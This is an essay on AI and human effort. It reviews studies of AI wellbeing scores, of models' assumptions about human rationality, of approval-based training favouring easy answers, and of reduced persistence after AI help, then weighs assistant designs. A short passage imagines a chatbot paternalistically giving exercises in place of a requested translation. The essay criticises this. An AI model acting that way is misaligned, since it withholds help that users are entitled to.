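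*AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 Center for AI Safety study led by Richard Ren, combines several measures of how good or bad an interaction seems to be for a model, including the model's choices, its self-reports and whether it tries to end the conversation. On the combined scale, where zero separates good from bad, intellectual and creative work scored 1.32, debugging and other coding 0.70, and tedious tasks −0.33.

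People have similar tastes, since they often enjoy demanding work and dislike boring work. Models don't tire as people do, so they may have picked up these tastes from what people write about their jobs. But they don't simply copy people, since formatting data scored 0.50. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes checking whether such measures agree and whether they predict what a model does in other settings. According to the Center for AI Safety, the measures agree more in larger models. These scores describe how models respond to their own tasks, and a model that avoids tedium might still advise a person to put up with it.

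### What models expect of people

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions by GPT-4o and other models with a large set of human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people made. When the models inferred what someone wanted from her choices, however, their inferences matched those of human judges. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' outputs reflect an assumption people also make, that others will act rationally.

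A model like this could agree with most human judges and still be wrong about pain, because the judges can be wrong too. Someone who hears that a man chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial will probably look for a sensible reason and overlook the possibility that he misjudged the pain.

More recent models still differ from people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models reproduced the direction of several human biases in business decisions but were closer to the best decision than people were. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering are even more rational. People usually value a mug more once they own it, but the models showed the reverse. If ownership explains why people overvalue the boxes they build, models may reverse that effect too.

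Training on psychology experiments may help models answer as people do, but perhaps only on familiar questions. Centaur is a language model further trained on people's responses in such experiments. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes of wording that greatly changed a question's meaning, and even Centaur's answers then differed notably from people's. Such changes matter in questions about effort, because the effect of climbing 270 stairs on a mug's value can reverse depending on whether someone "will climb" or "has climbed" them.

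None of these studies tests benign masochism or effort justification. The closest is *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), which reports that GPT-4o shows humanlike cognitive consistency and that free choice affects how strongly it does so. The effect of free choice is odd to call humanlike, because free choice made no difference to people's attitudes in the 39-laboratory replication. GPT-4o may have learned the effect from decades of textbooks that describe it, rather than from how people behave.

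A model could also pass a test of benign masochism by reproducing the results of Rozin's survey, which is probably in its training text. To avoid this, researchers could survey a new group of people about unfamiliar experiences and check whether the model predicts how many people enjoy each one and how much they like it. For effort justification, they could have a model predict how people would rate a dull club after initiations of varying severity, using details that don't appear in any published experiment.

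### When approval favours ease

A program trained on marathon entries may wrongly learn that people like pain. Training on people's immediate approval can cause the opposite mistake, teaching the program that people always want less effort. People usually compare two answers within minutes, when an answer that does the work for them is likely to look better than one that makes them think.

Suppose a student values a complete solution at 2 and a hint at 1 while reading them, but working from the hint would also teach her something worth 3 to her later. The hint is worth 4 in total and the solution 2. If she judges the answers by their value to her as she reads them and b is 1, she prefers the solution 73% of the time, and the program infers that the solution is worth 1 more than the hint. More ratings of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

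Asking the student to think about her long-term interests might not help much, because it is hard for students to judge how much they are learning when the work is easy. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* (2026) describes research on "desirable difficulties", such as spreading out practice and recalling facts from memory, which can make students do worse at first but remember more later. Easy learning often leaves students overestimating what they have mastered. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* makes a similar point about chatbots, whose polished answers can make students feel competent.

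### The case against frictionless AI

In *Against Frictionless AI* (2026), Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht argue that AI's greatest strength, removing friction from work and relationships, is also a liability. They think AI prioritizes outcomes over the process, although people value some things that only the process provides. In their view, people learn by struggling, form connections because they feel lonely and find meaning in their work, and AI puts all of this at risk when it makes everything easy.

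A university teacher interviewed for *Between Human and Machine* (2026) described the same loss. The teacher was thrilled to get a well-organised answer from a chatbot in seconds, but afterwards felt like a tourist who had reached the top of Everest by helicopter.

The argument is strongest for learning. Students who want to learn to write essays have to practise writing, so an essay from a chatbot doesn't give them what they want. The claim about loneliness is plausible if loneliness pushes people to seek company and a chatbot relieves it just enough that they stay at home. But loneliness is then useful only as a means to finding company, and many lonely people have nobody to seek out.

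AI's effect on meaning is the hardest to judge. People find effortful activities more meaningful, but not all effort is equally meaningful, and the students who took apart their Lego sets gained little from the extra work. AI could also free people to put effort into things they care about more. A woman who has a chatbot fill in her tax return may spend the afternoon climbing. Whether AI makes her life less meaningful depends on how she uses the time it saves, and she may not use it for anything she cares about more.

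### Giving up after getting help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this argument in three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first two, people worked through fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it the problems and their solutions, so people could get a solution by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third trial used reading questions. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how well they did.

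The table shows how people did on the final three problems. The effect sizes are in standard deviations.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, without AI | Effect | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, without AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 (not significant) |
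| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. In the second trial, everyone took a pretest alone, and the researchers excluded about an eighth of each group. The second trial is the largest and fairest of the three, and its effects are the smallest.

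Even there, people who had used AI solved fewer problems. They had practised less, which might explain the result even if they were no less motivated. The evidence that they gave up more easily is weaker, since the difference in skipping was clear only in the first and third trials. If they did give up more easily, Zentall's contrast effect could explain it, because a fraction problem would seem harder after a dozen that took no work. Liu, Christian and colleagues similarly suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take.

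In the second trial, 61% of people with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers, and 27% to get hints or clarification. Those who got answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who got hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people without AI. Hints may be less harmful than answers, but people chose how to use the assistant. The 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had it, so the more capable or motivated people probably relied on it less. The pretest showed no significant difference between these groups, but it had only three easy problems and may have missed a real difference.

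The trials lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so they can't show whether the effect lasts or builds up. They show what can happen when people get complete answers on demand. They didn't compare ways of training an assistant, so they can't show that training on approval makes assistants give such answers.

### Choosing ease on purpose

Someone who skips a fraction problem that earns her nothing extra may be making a good decision. People often know that they would learn more by doing something themselves and still prefer to have it done for them. A man who asks a chatbot to translate a letter from his landlord may have no wish to learn the language. If the chatbot gives him vocabulary exercises for his own good, it is being paternalistic, and he will reasonably look for another chatbot.

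The usual answer is that people don't know what they are giving up. *In praise of friction*, from UNSW BusinessThink, quotes Professor Gosline as saying that even when friction improves people's performance, "they often don't recognise it". This is a good reason to tell people what they might lose, but a weaker one to decide for them. The man with the letter could be wrong about how much he would learn and still be right that he doesn't want to spend his evening on it.

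Keeping some difficulty is easier to defend when removing it would harm other people. A hospital can require trainee doctors to read scans without AI because their future patients need them to be competent. Difficulty is also easier to defend for children, since adults already make them learn subjects like fractions. For everyone else, encouragement may be enough. MIT Sloan's *AI can ease friction in life, but some effort can be good* suggests that a culture of valuing effort can override people's natural tendency to avoid it. A running club does this without taking away easier options.

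Withholding relief from pain would be much worse than withholding the answer to a fraction problem. A model that had learned from memoirs that hardship builds character might advise someone with severe back pain to put up with it for a while. But the people who wrote those memoirs found something good in what happened to them, and the person with back pain has no reason to expect the same.

### Letting people ask for difficulty

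An assistant can avoid most of the paternalism by letting people choose how hard they want things to be. The simplest design gives answers by default and hints on request. Participants in the persistence trials had roughly this choice, and most took the answers. That may have suited people who were paid a few dollars to do fractions, but under this design a student who would rather struggle has to resist the easy option every time.

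Another design gives hints first and keeps the answer one click away. This makes people slightly more likely to choose the harder option while leaving the easier one available, though it would annoy anyone in a hurry. Liu, Christian and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and others in which practising maths with GPT-4 harmed high school students' performance once they no longer had it. A version designed to guide students partly prevented this harm.

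Assistants could also let people commit to a plan before the easy option tempts them. Someone learning Italian could tell her assistant on Sunday to give her only hints until Friday, and to make her wait an hour if she changes her mind. This would hold her to her own plan rather than to a company's idea of what is good for her. She should still be able to get out of it, because the plan itself may have been a mistake.

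Some workplaces briefly interrupt people to make them check an AI's output. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* compares these interruptions to speed bumps. They help people catch errors but do little for someone who wants a challenge, and Gosline warns that people quickly get used to them.

Liu, Christian and colleagues doubt that features like these will be enough, because users will always be tempted to hand over the work. They want developers to aim for users' long-term abilities as well as their immediate satisfaction. To do this, developers could ask users a month later whether an assistant had helped them. Their answers would capture some of what immediate ratings miss, but people who had struggled for a month might approve of the struggle partly to justify it. Developers would learn more by also testing what users can do without the assistant and asking them beforehand whether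 they want to learn anything.
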